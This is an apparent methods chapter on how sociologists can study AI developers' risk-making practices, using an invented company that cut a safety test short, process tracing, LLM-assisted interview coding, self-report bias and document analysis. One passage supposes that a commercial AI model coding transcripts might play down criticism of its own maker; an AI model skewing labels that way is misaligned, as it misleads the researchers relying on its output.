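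Researchers should look for cases that contradict a claim, because counting the passages that support it will not show where it fails. Suppose a study of several companies suggests that developers shorten tests when someone has promised a client a launch date. The researcher should then look for tests that ran in full despite a promised date, and for tests that were shortened without one. One company might have finished its test because the client's security staff had asked to see the results. The researcher would then narrow the claim to say that a promised date shortens a test unless someone outside the team is waiting for the results. The narrower claim is also more useful because it suggests a remedy, which is to have someone outside the team ask for the results.

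Researchers should code the questions as well as the answers, because a person's silence on a topic can count as a negative case only if someone asked about it. Coding the questions also helps researchers interpret what people do say. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for interviewing schoolchildren, points out that when a child says they hate homework, it may mean something different if the interviewer has just mentioned homework.

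### What a passage of interview talk can support

Even a correctly coded passage only records what someone said in an interview. In *Interviews and Inference*, the sociologist Tavory (2020) proposes deciding what each passage can reveal about life outside the interview. Tavory compares the interview to a window that may be open, closed or "refracted" (showing the outside world indirectly).

| Invented remark from Larkmere | Kind of evidence | What the researcher can infer |
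|---|---|---|
| "We held the planning meeting, then launched the next day." | Open | Events probably happened in this order |
| "We learn by shipping." | Refracted | People at Larkmere have this justification available, and may use it with one another |
| "Four more days would have cut the risk by a third." | Closed, if the speaker had never considered it before | Very little beyond the interview |

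Open passages mostly describe how, when and with whom something happened. They can still mislead, because interviewees speak with hindsight and may leave out what makes them look bad. Tavory also describes "agency bias", in which the interviewee tends to appear as the main actor because the interview puts them at the centre of the story. This matters for risk-making practices, which often have no main actor. For example, Larkmere's founder may say "I decided to go" about a date that resulted from a sales call, a holiday and a short meeting. Asking what nearly happened instead can help, because a delay that someone considered and dropped may have left no other trace.

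Tavory also argues that talk can change what other people do. In the 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and all but one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and campsites they visited served them. When he later asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, over 90% said no. Researchers usually cite this as proof that talk is a poor guide to action. Tavory points out that a couple who had heard such a refusal would probably have stayed away, so the business would have excluded them without having to turn them away. Similarly, if Larkmere's founder often says that the company never misses a launch date, engineers may stop proposing delays, and an observer would then never see the founder refuse one.

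### From a practice to a risk

Suppose the coding is sound and everyone agrees that Larkmere released its model on the sixth day of a ten-day test. To call this a risk-making practice, a researcher has to show four things:

1. The practice occurred.
2. It changed the system or its release.
3. The change made harm more likely or more severe.
4. Rival explanations fit the evidence less well.

Most interview studies of AI developers reach the first or second of these. Process tracing, a method from political science, can help with the rest. The researcher works out what evidence should exist if an explanation of a single case is true, then looks for it. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) explains the two main tests. A claim that fails a "hoop test" is rejected, but passing does not prove it. Passing a "smoking gun test" nearly proves the claim, but failing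 does not rule it out.

| Claim about the release | Evidence it must have | Evidence that would nearly settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Larkmere released the model before the test ended | A launch date before the last day of testing | Dated test results from after the launch, on the original plan |
| Stopping early changed what customers received | The last four days covered something new | The remaining tests find a flaw, and Larkmere withdraws the model to fix it |
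| The change made harm more likely | The flaw affects a feature that clients use | A client's email triggers a data leak that the old model, given the same email, does not produce |
| The promised date determined the launch | The promise came before the decision | A message from the founder ordering the launch whatever the test showed |

A hoop test gives more support when few false claims could pass it. Larkmere's two previous releases also went out early, so an early launch alone does little to explain why only this one caused a problem. Missing evidence also varies in weight. If someone had confirmed that a software fault caused the four odd results, there would probably be a bug report or a repair. Finding neither counts heavily against the explanation if the team normally records faults, but much less if the two engineers usually fix things without writing anything down.

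A researcher can estimate the added risk even if no leak occurs. Suppose that 20% of Larkmere's new models contain a serious flaw that the first six days of testing miss, that the last four days would catch half of these flaws, and that the company would delay the launch for 80% of those caught. Stopping early would then let an avoidable flaw through in 8% of releases (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.08). If Larkmere would have launched whatever the test found, the 80% becomes zero. Stopping early would then add no risk before the launch, and the researcher should study why the company ignores its tests. The researcher must weigh any added risk against the five-client limit and whatever was wrong with the old model.

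Much of the evidence will be weaker than either test requires. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) calls evidence that only slightly favours one explanation a "straw in the wind". Mahoney argues that several such pieces can add up. If each is twice as likely under one explanation as under its rival, three independent pieces turn even odds into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if three colleagues repeat an explanation they heard at the same meeting, their accounts are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

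Rival explanations don't always exclude each other. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that two explanations may work independently, so that confirming one does not test the other. The promise to the client and the belief in a software fault could both have contributed to the early launch. By contrast, the full test would either have caught a particular flaw or missed it. Results from the remaining four days should largely show which, provided nobody changed the test after hearing about a problem.

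### Letting an AI system do the coding

AI systems can apply a codebook to thousands of passages far faster than people, and they do best with concrete codes. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), a language model helped label 17,407 chatbot messages and other material. Agreement between the model and a human checker, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

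In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) asked whether human labels should be the standard for judging AI labels. Three trained people and five AI models applied a 72-item codebook to teachers' messages. The models agreed with the people less than the people agreed with one another. But when an independent expert compared pairs of human and AI labels without knowing their source, the expert chose the human labels in only 51.5% of the cases where there was a clear preference. For several codes, the human coders had agreed on a reading that the expert thought was too narrow.

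The choice of model mattered a lot. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's coding to the human coders' in 59% of decisive comparisons, but preferred the older GPT-4o's in only 40%. Opus's lead over the human coders could be due to chance. Fifteen codes still needed people, mostly because they required inferring an intention that the message didn't state. A single expert made all these judgements, and another might have sided with the human coders more often.

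People interviewed about risk often leave their intentions unstated, and the admissions that matter most are rare. In *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how well several models coded medical students' conversations with a simulated patient. GPT-4o's kappa was between 0.55 and 0.75 for the four common codes, but no higher than 0.25 for six of the eight rare ones. Sending uncertain or rare cases to experts raised overall agreement only from 0.62 to 0.66. A passage that the first model confidently mistook for something common would not have reached an expert. Newer models may well do better, but a researcher would have to test them on the codebook they plan to use.

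*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) used a 2024 model to label emails in which members of an open-source software organisation evaluated projects. The model did well in initial testing, but when a researcher checked 60 of its positive labels for each code, between 8% and 54% were wrong. A second AI check removed some of the wrong labels, but it reviewed only the passages that the first had labelled, so it could not recover any that the first had missed. One common error was to mistake a debate about a criterion for a use of it. A study of skipped tests would face a similar problem, since a model could count "we argued about whether six days is a full test" as an admission that a test had ended early.

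Errors can also create false differences between groups. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found that earlier models' mistakes on interviews with refugees varied with the interviewees' characteristics. If a model recognises engineers' blunt admissions that they shortened tests but misses managers' cautious ones, a study could wrongly conclude that managers rarely shorten tests. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science and found that AI errors led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31 to 50% of cases. Small changes in the model or its instructions could reverse a result, so a researcher should settle on both before looking at the findings.

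AI systems can also suggest codes and themes, but this is riskier because it requires more interpretation. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found that its model produced fewer and larger themes than a human analyst. At Larkmere, such a model might group the client's deadline and the dismissed results under "time pressure", hiding the difference between them. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports that persuasive justifications sometimes disguised weak codes, so a reviewer should read the passage before the model's explanation.

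Careful instructions help the model label transcripts. Tang and colleagues used 12 of their 72 interview transcripts to develop and test the instructions, then evaluated the model on the other 60. In the most elaborate set-up, refining the instructions raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.61. A researcher should also read a random sample of the passages that the model left unlabelled. If the researcher reads 200 of 2,000 such passages and finds no admission of a shortened test, the true share could still be about 1.5%, or roughly 30 missed admissions.

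### Keeping transcripts away from the company under study

Using a commercial model to code interviews carries the same danger as using one to test for re-identification, because the transcripts may go to the interviewees' own employer. Liu and colleagues used business accounts whose contracts barred the provider from training on their data. Such a contract helps, but the provider still receives the text, so the contract may not reassure an interviewee who criticised that provider.

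Running an openly available model on the researcher's own computer avoids the problem. Guven and colleagues add that it makes European data protection law easier to follow and prevents anyone from changing the model halfway through the study without the researcher knowing. However, *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these models can be hard for researchers without technical training to set up and maintain. A local model may also code less accurately, in which case people have to check more of its work.

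When interviews cover skipped tests, keeping the transcripts private is worth some extra checking. A researcher who still wants to use a commercial model should choose one from a company outside the study and get the participants' consent first. It would also make sense to test whether the model plays down criticism of the company that made it, by swapping the company names in some invented passages and seeing whether the labels change.

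## How far accounts and observations can be trusted

Two researchers coding an interview can agree that an engineer described a ten-day test, even if the test lasted only six days. Sociologists have argued since at least the 1930s about how closely what people say they do matches what they do. A few recent studies of AI developers have measured the difference.

### The case against relying on talk

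*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) introduced the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the error of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. One of its examples is a study by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, who asked employers about hiring a black applicant with a criminal record. The survey answers implied that about 62% would call such an applicant back. When young men posing as such applicants applied for real jobs, about 15% of employers called back. Richard LaPiere's study found a gap in the opposite direction, with hotels more welcoming in person than in their answers. A researcher therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that everyone exaggerates their virtues by the same amount.

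The size of the error also varies between groups. Jerolmack and Khan cite research showing that Americans report going to church about twice as often as they actually do, while Europeans don't exaggerate. By analogy, staff at an AI company that prides itself on safety may overstate how carefully they test, while staff at one that prides itself on speed may not. Comparing the two companies through interviews would then partly measure what each one values.

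Jerolmack and Khan don't think most of these people are lying. They argue that opinions and actions both depend on the situation, and that an interview differs from a shop floor. In one older study, factory workers overstated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher concluded that they had answered a different question, such as how often it was appropriate to go. When asked whether the company finishes its tests, Larkmere's head of product might similarly describe how often it should.

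In 1957, the sociologists Howard Becker and Blanche Geer made a similar case. They called participant observation "the most complete form of the sociological datum" because the observer sees an action and the events around it, and hears people explain it before, during and afterwards. They advised interviewers to state each inference openly and check it against observation or, if no check was possible, to limit their conclusions to what the data directly described.

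*Talk Is Cheap* makes a more moderate argument than its title suggests. Jerolmack and Khan accept the kinds of accounts that other research has shown to predict behaviour, such as voting intentions, and agree that interviews can help reconstruct past events and practices that no researcher can watch. Their criticism also exempts researchers who study only what things mean to people, provided they don't assume that those meanings guide behaviour.

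### What an observer would miss

Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan*, offered three suggestions for moderating the critique. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, objected more broadly that whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a question. They use interviews to learn how people classify the world, whom they respect, what they imagine and what they feel. For a book about love, Ann Swidler looked for the range of arguments people had available rather than their one "true" opinion, and sometimes challenged their reasoning to bring out that range. An interviewer at Larkmere could use the same approach to learn what people would count as a "blocker", which an observer might not learn even from hearing the word every week.

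Lamont and Swidler also point out that two people in the same meeting may be in very different positions. One may have savings and the other a family to support, and the observer may never find out without asking. Interviewers can choose whom to compare, for example safety engineers of equal seniority at six companies, whereas an observer usually has to study whichever company grants access. But Lamont and Swidler acknowledge that interviews encourage people to make their lives sound more coherent than they were, and that direct observation is better for studying how people interact.

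The dispute is easier to settle for particular claims. In *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, Small and Cook (2021) divide the question of whether people do what they say into several questions, four of which apply to Larkmere.

| What the speaker describes | Invented remark | Why it might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | "I think this model is safer than the last one." | The speaker wants to reassure the listener |
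| A past action | "We ran the test for ten days." | The speaker remembers the plan and not the event |
| A future action | "I would stop a launch if I had doubts." | The speaker has never tried it with a client waiting |
| A motive | "We launched early to learn from customers." | The speaker thought of the reason afterwards |

Jerolmack and Khan's criticism applies most strongly to the third remark, and a study that used it to predict the engineer's conduct would commit the attitudinal fallacy. The criticism is a weak objection to a study of what developers believe or how they justify themselves, such as the one by Orr and Davis. The entrepreneur's account of switching accuracy measures is a claim about a past action, so researchers should check it but not dismiss it.

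Small and Cook list five dangers in accounts of motives: deception, faulty memory, a preference for reasons that sound reasonable, a tendency to treat unplanned actions as deliberate, and a tendency to give one motive where there were several. They still defend asking about motives, partly because observers can't see a decision not to act. This matters for studying risk-making practices because many of them are omissions. An observer at Larkmere's planning meeting could see that nobody investigated the four odd results, but would have to ask whether anyone had considered investigating them and decided against it.

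### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how accurately developers judge the effect of AI on their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one.

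Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists a 38% saving.

The measured times were also self-reports, because the programmers recorded how long they spent on each task. These records were accurate enough to reveal the slowdown, so the trial doesn't show that self-reports are worthless. The programmers were wrong when they compared their work with how it would have gone without AI. In an interview about risk, the answer to "How many days did the last test run?" is therefore safer to trust than the answer to "How much does testing slow you down?"

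The trial was about speed, so it doesn't show that developers underestimate danger or forget that they cut a test short. It applies most directly to estimates of time, including the claim that a safeguard would delay a product too much. Many of the IBM developers cited engineering effort as an obstacle to safeguards. The effort was probably real, but their sense of how much time it took could be quite inaccurate.

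METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

METR thinks the true gain from AI was probably larger, because people who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, and those running several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task took. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

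*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says that the second experiment left the estimate for the original group essentially unchanged. By METR's figures, that estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread, which may explain the mistake. Anyone who relies on a striking number from a review should check it against the original source.

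### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and 200,000 transcripts of work with its programming tool, Claude Code. According to a summary of *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and put their productivity gain at 50%, up from 20%. The summary wrongly describes this as a doubling of productivity. The gain more than doubled, but productivity itself would have risen by a quarter (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

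The transcripts are useful because they record what people asked Claude to do, regardless of what they remember later. But they can't show how long the work would have taken without AI, which is the comparison that METR's programmers got wrong. They also can't confirm the estimate that staff would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. *Vibe Coding* notes that accepted code changes per engineer also rose, but that this measures the volume of output, not productivity.

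Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which appears to be the questionnaire for this study, begins by asking for the respondent's name. An employee who often accepts Claude's code without reading it might not want to say so under their own name to an employer that sells Claude. The survey then asks people to recall how much they used AI twelve months earlier, so the reported growth in use also depends on their memory.

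The finding most directly related to risk was that some staff said they worried about losing the technical skills they need to supervise AI well. Interviews are a good way to discover such a worry, but showing that it is justified would require a test. For example, researchers could give engineers AI-written code with known faults and see how many they catch, then repeat the test a year later.

Records from other companies suggest that developers asked only about their own productivity can truthfully report an improvement while their team's software is becoming less reliable. *Vibe Coding* reports data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

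Anthropic (2026) linked Claude users' survey answers to data on how they use Claude. A study of AI developers could, with their consent, use the same design to compare what they say about checking AI-written code with what they do.

### Different questions, different headlines

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made people three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the same workers gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers could be accurate. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a chart ten times faster, but the chart may matter little to the project.

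Surveys about AI risk differ even more. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about people's greatest worry and sorted the answers into about 50 categories. The well-known 3% is the share whose answers fell under existential risk. Alignment and control accounted for 4%, advanced AI for 2%, safety in general for 1.6% and disempowerment for 1%. Together, the five categories come to about 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category.

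In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Roughly 40% gave a probability above 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). A newspaper could use this survey to report that many AI researchers see a substantial chance of extinction, or the other survey to report that hardly any worry about it.

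The two results are compatible. Someone may think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, but worry more about misinformation because it is already doing harm. Of 100 researchers, 40 could hold the first view while only three named extinction as their greatest worry. The AI Impacts question also prompts people to consider the catastrophe and give a probability, even if they have never thought about it. To name extinction in the open question, people had to think of it themselves and rank it above every other concern.

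O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and hiding their uncertainty behind probabilities. The criticism is reasonable, but asking researchers for a single worry also hides part of their view, because it leaves out their second-greatest worry. An interviewer could begin with the open question, ask for a probability later, and then ask why the two answers differ.

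O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started it, but they analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of those invited. A large number of responses doesn't correct for differences between the people included in the analysis and those missing from it. Among the responses analysed, 3.4% worried most about extinction. Nobody knows the share among the missing people, but if it were 10%, the share among everyone invited would be 9.7% (0.043 × 3.4 + 0.957 × 10).

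Field surveyed 111 AI experts and graduate students, about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed. He identified two clusters of beliefs, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent, but many people did not fit neatly into either. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These answers can be consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

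Field also reports that the least concerned people knew the least about AI safety concepts. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can lead an AI system to seek the same things, such as its own survival. But in the detailed results, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little. Either figure shows that many were unfamiliar with the idea, but the 21% should not be quoted without the 37%.

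### How an observer changes what people do

Observation has its own sources of error. Lamont and Swidler point out that a researcher who joins a group creates an artificial situation, just as an interviewer does. In METR's first trial, the programmers typically recorded their screens, and most said that the study had not significantly affected how they worked, though this was another self-report. The second trial clearly changed what people did, since many held back tasks and one programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

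Developers who know that a sociologist is interested in risk may run a test for longer than usual. They may also behave differently because of who else is in the room. Small and Cook note that people under someone else's power often hide their attitudes by changing their behaviour. A safety engineer who disagrees with the founder's proposed launch date may nod anyway, and an observer could mistake the nod for agreement. A private interview could reveal the disagreement.

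People probably find it harder to keep up a performance when it costs money. A team can easily sound more cautious when a visitor is listening, but delaying a launch may lose a client. An observer can therefore trust actions that risk money more than remarks, and can check for a performance by comparing the first weeks of fieldwork with later ones.

Suppose that Larkmere's tests ran for six or seven days before an observer arrived, the full ten days during the visit, and six days after the observer left. The observer's presence would be a likely explanation for the longer tests, though a quieter sales period might also have given the team more time. Either way, the change would show that Larkmere could complete its tests, which would weaken any claim that the company had no choice but to cut them short.

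### Sympathy and hostility

Many sociologists have read a 1967 essay by Howard Becker as arguing that researchers inevitably take sides and should do so openly. A researcher's sympathies can influence a study well before anyone writes the conclusions. AI Impacts, which focuses on existential risk, asked for the probability of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues, who suspected that a few powerful voices had distorted the debate, asked a question that let other worries emerge. Each group's headline result suited its concerns, although both may have reported accurately.

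Field compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, and argues that the former could be catastrophic. He recruited most of his safety researchers through the fellowship programme he was affiliated with. When he found that unconcerned experts knew less about safety concepts, he suggested explaining them more clearly. A researcher with the opposite sympathies might have concluded that people who doubt the danger see no reason to study it. The survey can't show whether the doubt or the unfamiliarity came first.

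Even when a bias is known, it is hard to tell how much to correct for it. METR's own employees reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in its 2026 survey. METR suggests that they may have learned from its first trial to judge their productivity more accurately, or may have overreacted to that trial. AI may also be less useful for their work. METR leans slightly towards the first explanation, which is the most favourable to its staff.

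Researchers can reduce the problem by writing down what they expect before they start. METR collected forecasts before its first trial, so nobody could plausibly say afterwards that the slowdown had been obvious. A sociologist who expects to find recklessness at an AI company could list in advance the observations that would count against that expectation. They could also ask a colleague with different sympathies to read some of the field notes.

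### Findings that age within months

METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025, when the programmers mostly worked with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The second began two months after the first ended, and the central estimate for returning programmers changed from a slowdown to a speedup. The method also became harder to use, because fewer people would agree to work without AI. A statement such as "AI slows experienced programmers down" therefore needs a date and the names of the tools, or it will soon mislead people.

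Publication adds to the delay. O'Donovan and colleagues closed their survey in July 2024 and dated their paper March 2026, about 20 months later. Respondents may have changed their minds by then about what worried them most. The paper is still a useful record of opinion in the summer of 2024, and a researcher could ask the same question again to measure any change.

Findings about how organisations work may last longer. Forsythe and Sappington saw much the same habit about two decades apart. Deadlines and divided responsibilities are also likely to outlast any particular model. But researchers should not assume that what they saw in one year had always been there. Lamont and Swidler recall that anthropologists made this mistake about the Ilongot, a people in the Philippines, until Renato Rosaldo showed how much their society had changed.

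A fieldworker can deal with this by dating each claim separately. Suppose they find that Larkmere's engineers trust an AI agent to check code, and that nobody is responsible for reviewing the agent's mistakes. The first finding could be out of date as soon as the company changes agents, while the second may remain true until somebody reorganises the team.

### What AI experts think of research on people

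*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about how useful it is to collect data directly from people, through methods such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Researchers in every discipline generally saw value in it, and many thought qualitative methods were underused for explaining how harm comes about. Several technical researchers criticised their own field's habit of reducing complicated things to one score.

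The technical researchers nevertheless tended to value such work less than others did, and collaborated less often with people from other disciplines. Participants named shortages of time, money and research subjects as the main obstacles, and some described pressure from mentors and institutions. They also disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", or adding people to a study for show.

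Most participants came through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and about 71% worked in universities. Those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in research on people. The study therefore provides little evidence about how product engineers at frontier laboratories regard sociologists. It also mostly concerns research on people affected by AI, not on those who build it. The attitudinal fallacy applies here too, because a researcher who praises interviews in a survey may still reject an interview study when reviewing for a conference. Comparing the scores that the same reviewers give to interview studies and to technical papers could test this.

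### A checklist for judging a study

1. Does the claim concern what developers believe, what they did, what they would do or why they did it? Remarks about the future need the most caution.
2. Did the researcher see the practice, hear about it from someone who took part, or hear about it second-hand?
3. What exactly did people have to answer? An open question, a list and a request for a probability can produce three different headlines.
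4. How many people did the researcher approach, how many took part, and who is most likely to be missing?
5. Could the participants' employer identify them or read their answers?
6. When did the researcher collect the evidence, and which AI tools were people using at the time?
7. Who paid for the study, who granted access, and did the researcher report anything that went against their own expectations?
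8. What evidence of a different kind supports the claim?

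## Comparing fieldwork and interviews with documents

When researchers want evidence other than observations and interviews, documents are usually the easiest to get. AI companies publish a lot about their models, and lawsuits and leaks have made some of their private messages public. A researcher who hears that Larkmere cut a test short can look for a plan, a log or an email that confirms it. But people write documents for particular readers, and often have reasons to leave things out.

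### Who wrote it, for whom, and what a false statement would cost

Two kinds of document are specific to AI. A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and known problems. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Document | Author and readers | Cost of a false statement | What it can show | What it usually omits |
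|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Researchers, for reviewers and other researchers | Retraction, lost reputation | How a test works and what it found | Failed attempts and time pressure |
| System card | A company, for customers, officials and critics | Bad publicity, sometimes a fine | Which tests the company says it ran | Who wanted more time |
| Safety framework | A company, for governments and the public | Bad publicity, sometimes a fine | What the company promised | Whether staff kept the promise |
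| Job advertisement | A company, for applicants | Almost none | Work the company planned to have done | Whether the new employee had any power |
| Manifesto | An advocate, for supporters and the public | Almost none | Arguments for speed or caution | What anyone did on a given day |
| Securities filing | Executives and lawyers, for investors | Lawsuits, fines, prison for fraud | Money, major deals, disclosed incidents | Problems too small to affect investors |
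| Court exhibit | Often colleagues, for one another | Usually none expected at the time | What someone wrote on a known date | Whatever neither side wanted to use |
| Leak | Often colleagues, for one another | Usually none expected at the time | Private wording | The rest of the file |

A severe penalty for false statements makes them less likely but doesn't ensure that a document is complete. Lawyers who draft a securities filing tend to list every possible risk, because investors may sue over one they left out. A sentence saying that AI "may" cause harm is therefore weak evidence that the executives worry about it. A change from one year's filing to the next is more informative, because somebody had to decide to make it.

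The legal penalties for false statements by AI developers change over time. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A researcher comparing system cards from different years should therefore note which law applied to each. Even an accurate card may not explain how the company decided it had tested enough.

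Safety frameworks are better evidence of what companies count as dangerous than of what their staff do. According to *Whose Safety?*, most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require no action when a model discriminates. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Interviewers can draw questions from a framework, such as when a test result last came close to one of its thresholds.

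Job advertisements reveal plans that a company may not announce elsewhere. *What Can The Disaster-Focused Roles AI Companies Are Hiring For Tell Us* (Ascott, 2026) reports that Anthropic was looking for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and OpenAI for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. These advertisements can't show whether the people hired could delay a release. Companies take advertisements down once they fill a post, so researchers should save dated copies.

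Whoever leaks a document decides what to include, and a single alarming email may come from a long discussion that ended well. The number of leaks is also a poor measure of how many problems a company has. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the dismissed researchers' claim that their treatment would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, a year without leaks could be due to fear among staff as much as to good safety practice.

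### What researchers have learned from documents alone

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and five co-authors studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. They labelled the papers line by line and identified 59 values that authors used to justify or praise their work. The most common included performance, novelty and efficiency. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

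The papers are good evidence of what successful authors thought worth including. They are much weaker evidence of what those authors worried about, because conference papers are short and reviewers at the time did not expect a discussion of harm. An author could have spent weeks discussing misuse with colleagues and left it out. To find out, a researcher could interview people who wrote some of the 99 papers that did not mention negative effects.

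*Whose Safety?* covers far more papers in less depth. A language model classified 2,182 of 69,290 conference papers as mainly about AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The yearly number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and only 1.1%, or roughly 24 papers, studied people, compared with 10.5% of the papers on AI ethics. The people studied were not necessarily developers, so probably even fewer papers are about how developers create risk.

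The count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. It includes only 28 papers on biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive models and methods for controlling them, so a reader could wrongly conclude that hardly anyone works on these subjects. The count would also miss a small user study if the paper's abstract didn't mention it.

Such counts depend on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses a broader definition and a somewhat different set of conferences, and finds 2,874 papers purely about safety. It also maps coauthorship and reports that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Yet 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their work. The two groups may therefore be less separate than the 83.1%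 figure suggests, and people who never write a paper together may still talk regularly.

Counting papers can't explain why so few safety researchers study people. The obstacles Bo and colleagues heard about, such as a lack of time and money, offer some reasons, although the volunteers in their survey may not resemble the researchers who wrote the 2,182 papers.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociological study, combines three kinds of document to examine what expertise in AI safety consists of. It looks at selected safety experiments to see how researchers make speculative dangers tangible, for example by building a small version of the feared behaviour or stress-testing a model. Its maps of co-authorship show that people with mixed careers connect universities to companies, and job advertisements show how organisations describe candidates for work that nobody has clearly defined.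 The study concludes that AI safety is a "space between fields" in which universities, companies, charities and governments exchange people and resources, and that its ambiguity is useful rather than a sign of immaturity or deception.

The three kinds of document complement one another well, since advertisements give information about hiring that experiments lack, but none about what counts as proof. But the researchers selected the publications purposively, to suit their question, and maps drawn from such a selection can change when someone adds papers. Affiliations can also mislead, for instance when a student lists a university on work done during a fellowship elsewhere. None of the three kinds of document would show whether the ambiguity is useful when someone has to decide whether a model is safe to release.

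Manifestos are even further from daily work. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen calls for faster technological progress, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants research to serve marginalised communities. The paper examines each text's vision of the future, its values, its view of science and how much control it gives people over events. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy the text proposes.

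That finding partly reflects a broad definition of determinism. Someone who warns that a bridge will collapse unless engineers repair it isn't denying that people have a choice. DAIR's text explicitly says that people can refuse to build a technology, which makes it an awkward example of determinism. Three texts also can't represent three movements. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot, say that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. A fieldworker could also note whether developers use a manifesto's arguments when they set a launch date.

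### How an archive changed the explanation of the Challenger disaster

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because its rubber seals, called O-rings, did not close properly in the cold. A presidential commission learned that on the night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against it. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

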